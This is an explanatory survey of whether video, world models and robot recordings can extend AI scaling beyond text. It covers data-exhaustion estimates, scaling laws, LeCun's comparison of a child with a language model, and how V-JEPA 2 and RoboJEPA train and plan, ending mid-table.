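# Video, world models and robot data as possible new sources of AI scaling

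## What counts as a new source of scaling

In AI, scaling means improving a model by making it larger and training it on more data with more computation, while keeping its basic design much the same. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and data in tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of images or video frames. Developers can add compute as long as someone pays for chips and electricity, but they also need material to train on. For years that material was text, and since about 2024 it has also included problems with checkable answers. Some researchers and companies now think that video, learned models of how the world behaves, and recordings of robots at work could come next.

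### Text, then gradable problems

Text worked so well because nobody has to label it. In pretraining, a language model predicts each next token in a passage, then adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network that training sets) to make the actual next token more likely. The passage itself contains the right answers, and the internet supplied text almost free. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, puts GPT-4 five years and four orders of magnitude of compute after GPT-2, which was barely coherent.

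In 2024, while many observers believed this recipe was losing force, a new approach was taking off, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a survey of the evidence by a careers-advice charity. Developers had begun to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model writes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks which attempts reached the right answer, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Models soon went from hardly being able to multiply two numbers to winning coding competitions. Because one problem yields many attempts, developers can use compute to generate much of the training data. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned, adds that more compute at this stage gives more capable reasoning models.

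### How much text is left

Both materials have limits, and researchers have measured the limit on text more carefully. In a paper first released in 2022 and later rewritten, Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They start from Google's index of roughly 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, the index holds about 440 trillion tokens; a simulation that accounts for the uncertainty in each factor gives 510 trillion. Much web text is poor, so developers can use perhaps 10 to 40% of it without hurting performance. Training on that portion more than once then multiplies its effective size by two to five.

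The largest training sets of 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold gap closes in about four years, which agrees with the fuller projection's median exhaustion date of 2028 (80% interval 2026 to 2032). Exhaustion comes sooner if developers "overtrain", giving a smaller model more data than is efficient so that it costs less to run. Fivefold overtraining moves the date to 2027.

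These June 2024 figures replaced a much more pessimistic estimate from 2022, when the same group counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use it up by 2024. The group revised its estimate because of findings that carefully filtered web pages can outperform books and scientific papers as training material, and that models tolerate repeated passes over the same text. The estimated stock rose about thirtyfold, but the expected exhaustion date moved by only four years. Any one-off addition to the supply, of text or other data, has a similarly limited effect when demand multiplies every year.

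The 2024 estimate is still in use. *A Stargate for Data*, a July 2026 essay by willdepue, repeats the figure of 300 trillion, and *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites the group's projection of exhaustion within a few years. But Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues argue in *FLUX* (2026) that the real limit is the software that filters web pages. Their pipeline recovers 50 billion usable tokens from one web crawl, compared with 40 billion for an established rival, and a small model trained on its output needs about a third fewer tokens to reach the same benchmark score. If both gains carried over to the largest models and multiplied, they would nearly double the effective stock, but demand growing at its historical rate would absorb the increase in about nine months.

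Gradable problems may be running short too. willdepue reports that laboratories are using up the hard mathematics and coding tasks available online and now pay experts to write new ones. People disagree about whether models can write their own. Synthetic data, meaning data that models generate, has worked best in mathematics and code, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expects AI that automates its own research to learn how to learn efficiently, mostly from digital material. Tom Reed, formerly of the think tank GovAI, replies that much of the necessary knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. Records of the physical world matter far more if Reed is right.

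Video and robot data are not the only possible ways to keep scaling if text runs short. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that enlarging models while holding the data fixed would deliver the equivalent of up to two further orders of magnitude of compute before the gains level off. Epoch AI expects reasoning training to let compute keep growing while human-provided data grows much more slowly. Villalobos and colleagues also doubted that the web held enough video to prevent a bottleneck.

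### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. In its simplest form:

L(C) = E + (C₀/C)^b

L is the loss, the model's average error on data kept out of training. For a language model it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. C is training compute. E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because some of what comes next is unpredictable. C₀ is a constant, the compute at which the loss is one unit above E, and b sets how fast the loss remaining above E shrinks as compute grows.

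If b = 0.2, ten times the compute cuts the error above the floor by about 37%, because 10^(−0.2) ≈ 0.63. The following figures assume a floor of 2 and start at C₀.

| Compute | Error above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| C₀ | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 C₀ | 0.63 | 2.63 |
| 100 C₀ | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 C₀ | 0.25 | 2.25 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the row above and gives a smaller absolute improvement. Halving the error above the floor takes 32 (2^5) times the compute. The returns diminish severely but predictably, so a company can commit billions of dollars to a training run before seeing its result.

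The formula does not show how loss depends on data, but a longer version does. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on systems that sense and act in the physical world, gives the loss as the floor plus one term that falls with the number of parameters, N, and another that falls with the number of training tokens, D. Compute, C, is about 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token. If both terms fall with the same exponent, the best use of extra compute is to raise N and D in equal proportion, each as the square root of C. The two terms then combine into the single term above, with half that exponent. A hundredfold rise in compute therefore requires ten times the data. Villalobos and colleagues use this relation, with 20 tokens per parameter, to find the compute at which text runs out. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 400 trillion tokens.

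The exponents in scaling laws are less certain than the laws' mathematical form. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the best-known early laws in 2020 and concluded that most additional compute should go into parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow together. According to *Physical AI*, later work traced most of the disagreement to differences in counting methods and training settings. A reported exponent for video or robot data therefore depends partly on such choices.

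A falling loss shows that a model's predictions are improving on average, but it can hide whether the model has learned a particular skill. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a skill such as carrying a digit in long multiplication, and mastering that skill lowers the loss on those tokens by 2 units. The overall loss drops by 0.002, too little to notice on the curve. The loss can also keep falling while the model still lacks the skill. Epoch AI finds that once a task begins to respond to scaling, its further improvement tends to be predictable, but that some tasks show little response. Loss curves can't be used to predict when those tasks will start to respond.

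Prediction loss is a weaker guide to general ability for video than for text. Much of the error in predicting frames comes from texture, lighting and leaves moving in the wind. The lowest achievable loss also differs between video and text, so the two losses are not on the same scale. A smooth curve would show that models can learn video at scale, but not whether they had become any better at arithmetic. In robotics, prediction error can be an unreliable guide even to performance on robot tasks, since the controller with the lowest error does not always complete the most tasks.

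### Three meanings of "world model"

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, calls "world model" "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today" (quoted in ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). The term currently has at least three uses.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, uses "world model" to mean something that lets an agent predict the results of its own actions. *Physical AI* describes a system in which an encoder compresses the agent's past observations into an internal state, and a transition model predicts the next state from that state and a proposed action. A planner uses the model to simulate several candidate sequences of actions, scores the predicted outcomes and acts on the best. Errors accumulate as the simulation gets longer, so the agent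 has to correct its state against new observations. The idea predates modern neural networks, as Richard Sutton's Dyna used a learned model to give an agent additional experience in 1991. This kind of model needs data that includes actions. A model trained only on video can learn that people who reach for a drawer usually open it, but still be unable to distinguish the effect of a robot pushing the drawer from the effect of pulling it.

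Li tends to use "world model" for systems that generate places. World Labs' Marble turns text, photographs or video into a three-dimensional environment, and Google DeepMind's Genie 2 produces a game-like scene that responds to a player for a minute or two. Chatellier (2026), in *From language models to world models*, an article for the French data protection authority CNIL, does not count ordinary video generators such as OpenAI's Sora as world models, because the finished clip is fixed and viewers cannot test what a different action would have caused. *Physical AI* makes a finer distinction between moving the camera and pushing an object. A model may redraw a room correctly from every new viewpoint but be unable to predict what happens when somebody pushes the table.

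The term also appears in arguments about language models that were not built as simulators. Suppose a model reads that someone puts a ball in a cup, carries the cup to the kitchen and turns it over, and the model then answers correctly that the ball is in the kitchen. An observer may infer that the network keeps some internal picture of the scene, but the answer could also come from recall of similar passages. Chatellier relays the sceptical view that language models have only an encyclopaedic knowledge of the physical world, and observes that models which also take in images and video respect physical law in some answers and reason inconsistently in others. *Physical AI* requires testable abilities, such as identifying what the present evidence cannot determine, and does not accept a fluent explanation as proof.

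These uses bear on scaling in different ways. A planning model is trained on recordings with actions attached. A scene generator is trained on video and might also produce training material, if agents can learn inside its scenes. Training may produce an internal picture, and stronger evidence of one in models trained only on text would weaken the case that video is necessary. A workable definition of a world model, covering both planning models and interactive scene generators, is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, usually given an action.

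### Supply, returns, transfer and cost

Whether a kind of data is a new source of scaling or merely useful depends on how much of it exists, whether more of it brings predictable gains, whether those gains extend to different kinds of tasks, and what it costs. Web text did well on all four criteria, so the standard is high.

Counts of hours or tokens overstate the supply of useful data when the samples are similar. *Physical AI* cites evidence that the benefit of training a language model on the same text falls quickly after about four passes. Consecutive video frames, or a robot's fiftieth recording of the same grasp, are nearly repeats.

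An upward curve is weak evidence that returns will continue with scale. The trends that Kaplan and colleagues found in text held in some cases across more than seven orders of magnitude. A persuasive result for video or robot data would fit a curve to small runs and use it to predict a larger run that was left out of the fit. It would also plot task success as well as loss.

The claim that these data could follow text as a source of scaling depends most on transfer, meaning whether training on them improves general cognitive capability as well as embodied skill. General cognitive capability means performance on language, mathematics, coding and abstract reasoning, which need no body or camera. Embodied skill means perceiving, moving and handling objects through a robot or a simulated body. A clean test would be to train two models on the same text, give only one of them video as well, and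 compare both on problems in words and symbols. Robots that fold laundry better may be worth a great deal of money, but their improvement would be little evidence of whether a language model had gained general cognitive capability.

The formula L(C) leaves out the cost of collecting data, such as cameras, robots and the wages of the people who operate them. That omission mattered little for web text, which other people had already written and posted. An hour of robot data has to improve a model more than the same money would if it were spent on private records or tasks written by experts. Those make up much of the spending on outside data, which willdepue puts at roughly $7 billion a year and expects to exceed $100 billion by 2030.

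## The argument that intelligence needs more than text

A shortage of text is one reason to train on video. Some researchers go further and argue that text would not be enough even if it never ran out, because people learn most of what they know about the world by seeing and acting, long before they can read. These researchers conclude that AI needs video and experience to match human intelligence. The best-known version of the argument compares a language model with a four-year-old.

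### A child's first four years

Yann LeCun presented his latest figures at Brown University in April 2026. In the lecture's slides, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, takes a typical training set to be 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each:

30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Someone reading 250 words a minute for nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to finish it. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day. The two optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain, have about 2 million fibres between them. LeCun assumes that each fibre carries one byte a second, which makes 2 megabytes a second in all:

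16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

So the child has taken in slightly more data than the language model, through the eyes alone.

LeCun used to claim a much larger gap. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records a version in which each fibre carried 10 bytes a second, the language model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, and the child had seen 50 times more data. The ratio has since fallen to about one, partly because training sets have grown but mainly because LeCun now assumes a tenth of the traffic per fibre. A ratio that depends so much on a guess about nerves is a weak basis for any conclusion about learning.

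The amount of text in the comparison is also uncertain. Speaking in Paris in July 2026, LeCun treated 10¹⁴ bytes as roughly the amount of public text on the internet, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. The page counts that Villalobos and colleagues use imply that Google's index holds about 1.75 × 10¹⁵ bytes of plain text, about 15 times the amount of data a four-year-old has seen.

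### Bytes are not information

Bytes measure the space a recording takes up, which can be far more than the information in it. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for ten minutes receives 1.2 gigabytes by LeCun's count, nearly all of it a repeat of the first second. A participant in the online discussion *Data and tokens a 30 year old human trains on* points out that the retina discards most visual data before it reaches the optic nerve. LeCun's count already excludes that data because it starts at the optic nerve, but it still includes the repetition.

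Text is repetitive too, so the comparison depends on which compresses further, text or visual input. If, for illustration, text shrank fourfold and a child's visual input a hundredfold, the child would have received about a twentieth as much information as the model.

*On the efficiency of human intelligence*, a 2023 blog post, calculates how much information a child would have to take in each second to match a language model's training data. Three years of life at 12 waking hours a day contain about 47 million seconds, and the 65-billion-parameter Llama model learned from 22.4 trillion bits of text. The child has therefore received more data than the model only if each second of experience holds more than 474 kilobits. LeCun's figure of 2 megabytes a second is 34 times that threshold, but the rate of a compressed video of modest quality is close to it, so the result depends on which figure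 is used.

LeCun considers the redundancy of video an advantage. In self-supervised learning, a model predicts a hidden part of its input from the visible part, and it can learn only if the two are related. Video is full of such relations, whereas a model could learn nothing from random pixels. This explains why a model can start learning from unlabelled video, but scaling depends on how useful the later hours are, and redundancy does not make the ten-thousandth hour as useful as the first.

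People who have been blind since infancy are a harder case for LeCun's comparison, because they learn to talk, reason and do mathematics while receiving almost none of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one and became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711. Blind children still hear, touch things and move about, so this does not show that language alone is sufficient. But human reasoning clearly does not depend on receiving that much visual data.

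The gap in language input is much larger, and here the model receives more than the child. Frank (2023) puts a soft upper limit of about a million words a month on the speech a child hears, or roughly 50 million words by the age of four. LeCun's training set contains 20 trillion words, about 400,000 times as many. Sensory experience may help explain how children learn language from so few words, as LeCun supposes, but so may the brain's inherited structure or a more efficient way of learning.

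### How much video there is

If a developer samples one frame a second and splits each frame into 256 patches, with one token per patch, an hour of video becomes 3,600 × 256 = 921,600 tokens, and a million hours becomes about 0.9 trillion. At that rate, a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours come to only 15 billion tokens, about one two-thousandth of the 30 trillion in LeCun's text corpus.

To indicate the world's supply of video, LeCun says people upload 16,000 hours to YouTube every 30 minutes. That is about 280 million hours a year. The number of tokens in that video depends heavily on how densely a developer samples it.

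| Sampling | Tokens per hour | One million hours | One year of YouTube uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame a second, 64 tokens a frame | 0.23 million | 0.23 trillion | 65 trillion |
| 1 frame a second, 256 tokens a frame | 0.92 million | 0.92 trillion | 258 trillion |
| 4 frames a second, 256 tokens a frame | 3.7 million | 3.7 trillion | 1,030 trillion |
| 24 frames a second, 256 tokens a frame | 22 million | 22 trillion | 6,200 trillion |

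The same videos yield almost a hundred times as many tokens in the last row as in the first, although the extra frames add little. This makes companies' claims about their video data hard to interpret. Midha and Song (2024), writing on the website of the investment firm a16z, say the data used for a video model from Song's company, Luma, amounts to hundreds of trillions of tokens "if measured in relation to language data". Two hundred trillion tokens would take more than 200 million hours of video at one frame a second, but about 9 million hours at 24 frames a second.

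Ten years of YouTube uploads at the current rate would total 2.8 billion hours. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, that is about 2,600 trillion tokens, nearly nine times the effective stock of text that Villalobos and colleagues estimate. If a video token were as useful as a text token, and training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the video would delay running out of data by about two and a half years. The real gain is probably smaller, because much of YouTube is music, people talking to a camera and copies of other clips.

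French Tech Journal also reports LeCun's view that data is not the constraint, and his own figures support it. Meta trained its V-JEPA 2 video model on a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet LeCun says that today's robots come nowhere near the abilities of a house cat. If a model can watch that much video and still lack a child's competence, more hours of video are not the main thing it needs. LeCun blames how models learn and proposes a different architecture. The comparison with a child therefore gives little support to the idea that feeding more video to existing methods will produce gains like those from text.

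### Legal limits on video

LeCun has described online video as easy to obtain and public. *Data-hungry World Models* (Chatellier, 2026), a second article for the French data protection authority, questions the word "public" by quoting it with a "sic". Anyone can watch a YouTube clip, but that does not mean the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) permits every use of footage of the people in it. Scraped footage can show faces, homes and children, and those people may never learn that a developer has copied it, let alone get it erased. Film-makers and other rights holders may also have to give consent.

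The GDPR does not forbid very large training sets, but its principle of data minimisation requires developers to work out, before training, which personal data they need. This is hard for a developer who wants a model to learn how the world works in general, since almost any footage might be relevant. LeCun recommends video from smart glasses because it shows everyday tasks from the wearer's point of view, but Chatellier warns that such recordings could count as sensitive or highly personal data.

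Platforms add their own restrictions. YouTube's terms of service forbid automated downloading without permission, which gives its owner, Google, an advantage over other developers. The supply any one company can lawfully use may therefore be much smaller than the totals in the table.

### What text may leave out

LeCun's deeper argument, in a passage that Chatellier quotes, is that much of human common sense appears in no text, because people acquire it by dealing with the physical world. He holds that a language model, which lacks this experience, picks up only a superficial version. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he also said that almost no current agents can predict what their actions will do, and that acting without this ability "might be dangerous".

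His evidence is what roboticists call Moravec's paradox, that tasks people find easy are hard for AI, and the reverse. AI systems can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they cannot clear a dinner table, which a ten-year-old can do without training, or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can.

All the failures on this list involve physical skill, while all the successes involve general cognitive ability, which is good evidence that robots need physical data. To conclude that all human-level intelligence needs such data, LeCun requires a further premise, that abstract abilities depend on physical ones. He suggests one when he defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training. A system that had to learn every new task from thousands of examples would fail that test even if all its tasks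 were verbal. In an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he adds that much of human thought "has nothing to do with language". That may well be true of people, but a machine may not have to reach the same abilities in the same way. Gamble's firm has invested in LeCun's company, which has raised over $1 billion to build world models, so both have a financial interest in the argument. At best, LeCun expects researchers to be convinced within five years that they are on a good path.

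Fei-Fei Li bases her case on what she calls spatial intelligence. In a June 2026 essay that ABC News quotes, she writes that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time". Her examples are how light falls on a surface, how a garden looks from an angle that no camera has captured, and how objects respond to force. On a podcast she called language models "wordsmiths in the dark", according to the blog post *World models learning to see*. Her argument is persuasive for the products her company makes, since a written description of a garden leaves out most of what an architect or a robot needs to know. It is less persuasive as an argument about reasoning, since Saunderson taught optics without being able to see how light falls on a surface.

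David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, focus more on who produces the data. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI is approaching the limits of what it can learn from human data and that future agents will learn mostly from their own interactions. An agent would act over long periods, observe the consequences and pursue rewards from its environment instead of from a person's judgement of its answers. Their examples include AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics system, which started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking program.

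Experience in Silver and Sutton's sense can be entirely digital, as it was for AlphaProof. A recording of other people's actions does not count, because the learner chooses nothing and receives no reward. Their essay therefore supports interactive world models and robots that learn from practice, but it gives little support to training on YouTube videos.

### The theorem that general agents contain world models

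*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which is sometimes taken to settle the question, proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. The proof assumes a fixed list of states and actions, an unchanging probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and an agent that can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times that of a perfect agent, where δ is the highest failure rate allowed relative to that agent.

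The proof shows how an observer can extract the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose that a push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. The agent's goal is to push the door 100 times and either open it at most k times or open it more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of the two. A competent agent picks the likelier option. It bets on "more" when k is 50, on "at most" when k is 90, and it switches at around 70. The observer can read the probability of 0.7 from the choices alone, and can do the same for every other state, action and outcome. The error in the estimated probability, P̂, obeys

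|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. An agent that pursues longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model, even if it fails often. Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be perfect at its task even if its choices carry no information about the probabilities, so it need not have a world model.

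They tested the method on a random environment of 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the goals got longer, at about the predicted rate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. For random agents, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin on every bet would achieve at least half of the best possible chance while knowing nothing.

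The result supports LeCun's view that capable agents need world models, but not the view that they need video, because it holds for any sufficiently competent agent, however it was trained. If a model trained only on text could reliably carry out long tasks in a kitchen, the theorem would imply that it contained a model of the kitchen learned from text. The proof also concerns one environment at a time, so it implies only that a general agent for software needs a model of the software. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a world model need capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. The proof also does not establish that the agent uses its model to plan.

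Richens and colleagues do draw one conclusion that favours learning from experience. Where developers cannot learn an accurate model of a domain in advance, an agent will have to learn some of it by interacting, and the speed of that interaction limits its progress. This is closer to Silver and Sutton's position than to an argument for passive video. It is also compatible with the theory, described in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, that language models form models of the world by predicting the next token. Supporters of that theory point to benchmark results and to evidence that different large models develop similar internal representations.

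### Why text worked first

Video has been plentiful for years, so anyone who believes that it holds the essential knowledge has to explain why models trained on text advanced so much faster. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, offers an explanation in his essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025). He suggests that language models may be copying the results of human learning rather than learning as people do. People worked to understand the world and wrote down their thoughts, and a model that predicts their writing acquires a crude copy of their mental processes. Levine compares this to an extremely indirect brain scan. On his account, video prediction has not given the same results because a video model is trained on recordings of the world without people's thoughts about it, and has to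 learn for itself what writers already knew.

If Levine is right, the success of scaling on text is a poor guide to how well scaling on video will work. A textbook page contains conclusions that many people have already drawn from experience, whereas a model trained on kitchen footage would have to draw its own. Video of people explaining what they are doing would be an exception, though much of its value might be in the transcript.

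Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*, interpret the same history more hopefully. They observe that text and video are both abundant and can both be used for training without labels, but that developers have mostly confined video generation to entertainment. They consider video underused because it records physical information that is hard to put into words. The Decoder reports that researchers at Meta and New York University argue against relying on text by comparing it to the shadows in Plato's cave, cast by a reality that language models have never seen. Levine and Yang's group agree that video contains something text lacks, but disagree over whether next-frame prediction can extract it, which only experiments can decide.

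Robotics, Levine's own field, offers some evidence that text contains more common sense than LeCun allows. In his interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine defines common sense as making reasonable guesses about what might happen without having to experience the mistake first. He says that about five years earlier, roboticists had almost no idea how to give machines this ability. Now they can ask a language model, or one that also takes images, what will happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign, and get a sensible answer, though he adds that the answers fall short of expert behaviour. Here knowledge transfers from language to robots, the reverse of the transfer needed for robot data to be a source of general cognitive capability.

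Language-based systems have also kept improving in areas where a lack of physical experience might have held them back. LeCun now lists proving theorems among their achievements, and much of the progress in mathematics came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These systems have recently made large gains on interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover by trial and error, without instructions. Such puzzles come close to LeCun's own test of intelligence, the ability to handle a new problem with minimal training. This evidence is limited because many of the systems train on images as well as text, and a puzzle with a few fixed rules is much simpler than a kitchen. But the gains make it harder to argue that abstract reasoning requires a model that has learned by observing the physical world.

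## Predicting video in a compressed representation: V-JEPA and RoboJEPA

LeCun argues that video has helped models little so far because they learn from it in the wrong way. In 2022 he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a compressed description of the missing part of its input instead of the missing pixels. His colleagues at Meta applied the design to still images in 2023 and to video in 2024. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) extended it to robot models with up to 8 billion parameters. The paper also fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and checked it against the larger ones, which few researchers have done for models of the physical world.

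### How a JEPA trains

A JEPA learns by filling gaps, as a language model does, but the answers it has to match come from another neural network and not from the data itself. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the procedure for video. The training program cuts a short clip into blocks 16 pixels high, 16 pixels wide and two frames deep, and each block becomes a token. It then removes some of the tokens. An encoder network processes the rest and produces a vector, a list of up to 1,408 numbers, for each one. A smaller network, the predictor, takes these vectors together with placeholders that mark where the missing blocks were, and produces a vector for every missing block. Meanwhile a second copy of the encoder, the target encoder, processes the complete clip and produces the vectors that the predictor should have matched. Training minimises

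‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y) ‖₁

Here x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the complete clip and Δ stands for the placeholders. E is the encoder, P the predictor and Ē the target encoder. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers, taken only over the missing blocks.

This objective has a trivial solution. If both encoders produced the same vector for every video, the predictor would always be right and nobody would have learned anything about video. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, they do not let training adjust the target encoder to reduce the error. The target encoder's weights simply trail behind the main encoder's as a moving average:

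Ē ← m·Ē + (1 − m)·E

If m = 0.999, for example, each training step moves the target encoder's weights 0.1% of the way towards the main encoder's, and after 1,000 steps the original weights still contribute about 37% of the average. The predictor's target therefore changes slowly, and it improves as the encoder does.

Updating the target slowly is a practical remedy for collapse, but it can still go wrong. *Human-JEPA* (2026), which adapts a video JEPA to footage of people, reports that continued pretraining silently ruined the encoder's detailed features because the target drifted. Anchoring the targets for those features to the encoder's frozen starting point solved the problem. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid a moving target by training a target encoder to predict pixels, freezing it, and then training a second encoder to match its output. With the same pretraining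 compute, the second encoder classified video better than V-JEPA 2 did. So the slow update is only one way to avoid collapse, and predicting pixels can be a useful first stage.

Assran and colleagues avoid predicting pixels because much of the error in video prediction comes from unpredictable detail, such as moving leaves. A pixel model that correctly predicts a ball's path across a field still incurs a loss for every blade of grass it gets wrong, and uses capacity to reduce that loss. A JEPA's encoder can leave such detail out of its vectors, but it may also leave out detail that a later task needs, and nothing in the objective prevents this. Prediction errors from different encoders are not comparable, because each encoder defines its own scale.

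Some uncertainty remains even when a model leaves out detail. *VJEPA* (2026), which proposes a probabilistic version of V-JEPA, points out that the original makes a single deterministic prediction. If a balanced pencil could fall left or right, the prediction with the lowest average error may be a compromise that matches neither outcome.

### What V-JEPA 2 gained from scale

Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, trained the first V-JEPA models with this objective alone. The models did particularly well on tests that require distinguishing fine movements, where large image models did worse. V-JEPA 2 then scaled up the whole training method. To measure the effect, Assran and colleagues froze each encoder, trained a small classifier on its output, and averaged the accuracy over six tests of recognising actions,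 movements and objects.

| Change | From | To | Gain in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 2 million clips | 22 million clips | 1.0 point |
| Encoder size | 300 million parameters | 1 billion parameters | 1.5 points |
| Training length | 90,000 steps | 252,000 steps | 0.8 points |
| Resolution and clip length | 256 pixels, 16 frames | 384 pixels, 64 frames | about 0.7 points |

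Together the changes added 4.0 points and brought the average to 88.2%. Each one helped, but eleven times the data added only one point, and clips longer than 64 frames added nothing. Gains look small as accuracy approaches 100%, and larger encoders benefited more than small ones from the full dataset. Still, the experiments took only one step along each of four dimensions, which is too few to fit a curve or predict the results of a run ten times larger.

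The choice of video mattered at least as much as the amount. Most of the hours come from a large YouTube collection, which Assran and colleagues filtered to keep scenes resembling those in established action datasets. A model trained on the filtered collection beat one trained on the unfiltered version by 1.4 points, more than the elevenfold expansion had added. The researchers also set by hand how often to sample each source, so the headline figure of over a million hours is a poor guide to what the model learned from. Kinetics, a 614-hour set of short action clips, supplies 18.8% of the samples, the same share as the 1.6-million-hour YouTube collection.

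The finished encoder did well on tests of movement and anticipation. It identified 77.3% of the actions in Something-Something v2, a collection of clips of people handling objects. On a test of predicting what a cook will do next, it scored 39.7 on a measure that allows five guesses, 44% higher than the previous best model.

### Planning toward a goal image

V-JEPA 2 fills gaps in video, but its predictions do not take actions into account. To make it useful for control, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on recordings from DROID, a public dataset that people made by steering a Franka robot arm by hand. The new predictor receives the representation of the current frame, the state of the arm, and an action, given as seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. It predicts the representation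 of the next frame.

This stage needed very little robot data. Assran and colleagues report under 62 hours, while Zholus and colleagues report about 26, which is the total if each of the 23,000 recordings supplies one four-second clip. The system therefore learned most of what it knows about how things look from internet video, and it learned how the arm's commands change the scene from the robot recordings.

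Suppose the arm has to lift a cup. A person supplies a picture of the finished state, with the cup in the air, and the encoder turns it into a representation, z_g. A planner then looks for the sequence of H actions whose predicted result lies closest to the goal:

a* = argmin ‖ ẑ(t+H) − z_g ‖₁

The planner cannot try every possible sequence of actions, so it uses the cross-entropy method. It draws many sequences at random, runs each through the predictor, keeps the few that end nearest to the goal, and draws new ones similar to those. After several rounds it settles on a plan. The robot carries out only the start of the plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the search begins again, so prediction errors have little time to accumulate. The robot needs no reward signal and no training on the particular task.

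Assran and colleagues tried this on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID. In three tests of moving to a position, the gripper always came within 4 centimetres of its goal. The arms could also pick up unfamiliar objects and place them elsewhere, but the planner needed two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

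The search takes a lot of computation. In RoboJEPA's tests on a real arm, the planner compares 4,096 five-step sequences in each of 15 rounds before its first move, which requires about 307,000 predicted steps. With several processors working in parallel, the 8-billion-parameter model takes several seconds to plan, which is too slow for tasks like catching a falling glass.

### Why the older encoder did not scale

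Zholus and colleagues first tried building larger predictors on the V-JEPA 2 encoder, but beyond a certain size the predictor often collapsed, even though the encoder was frozen. Adding data made training unstable or caused it to diverge. Scaling became predictable only after they switched to *V-JEPA 2.1*, which Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues had released in March 2026.

The newer encoder focuses on dense features, which accurately describe what is in each part of the picture and where it is. Mur-Labadia and colleagues computed the training loss on visible blocks as well as missing ones, applied the objective at several depths in the network, used separate input stages for images and video, and enlarged both the model and the dataset. With the newer encoder, a real robot's grasping success rate was 20 percentage points higher than with V-JEPA 2-AC.

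Zholus and colleagues collected published scores for the two encoders:

| Test | V-JEPA 2 (1 billion parameters) | V-JEPA 2.1 (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising actions (Something-Something v2) | 77.3% | 77.7% |
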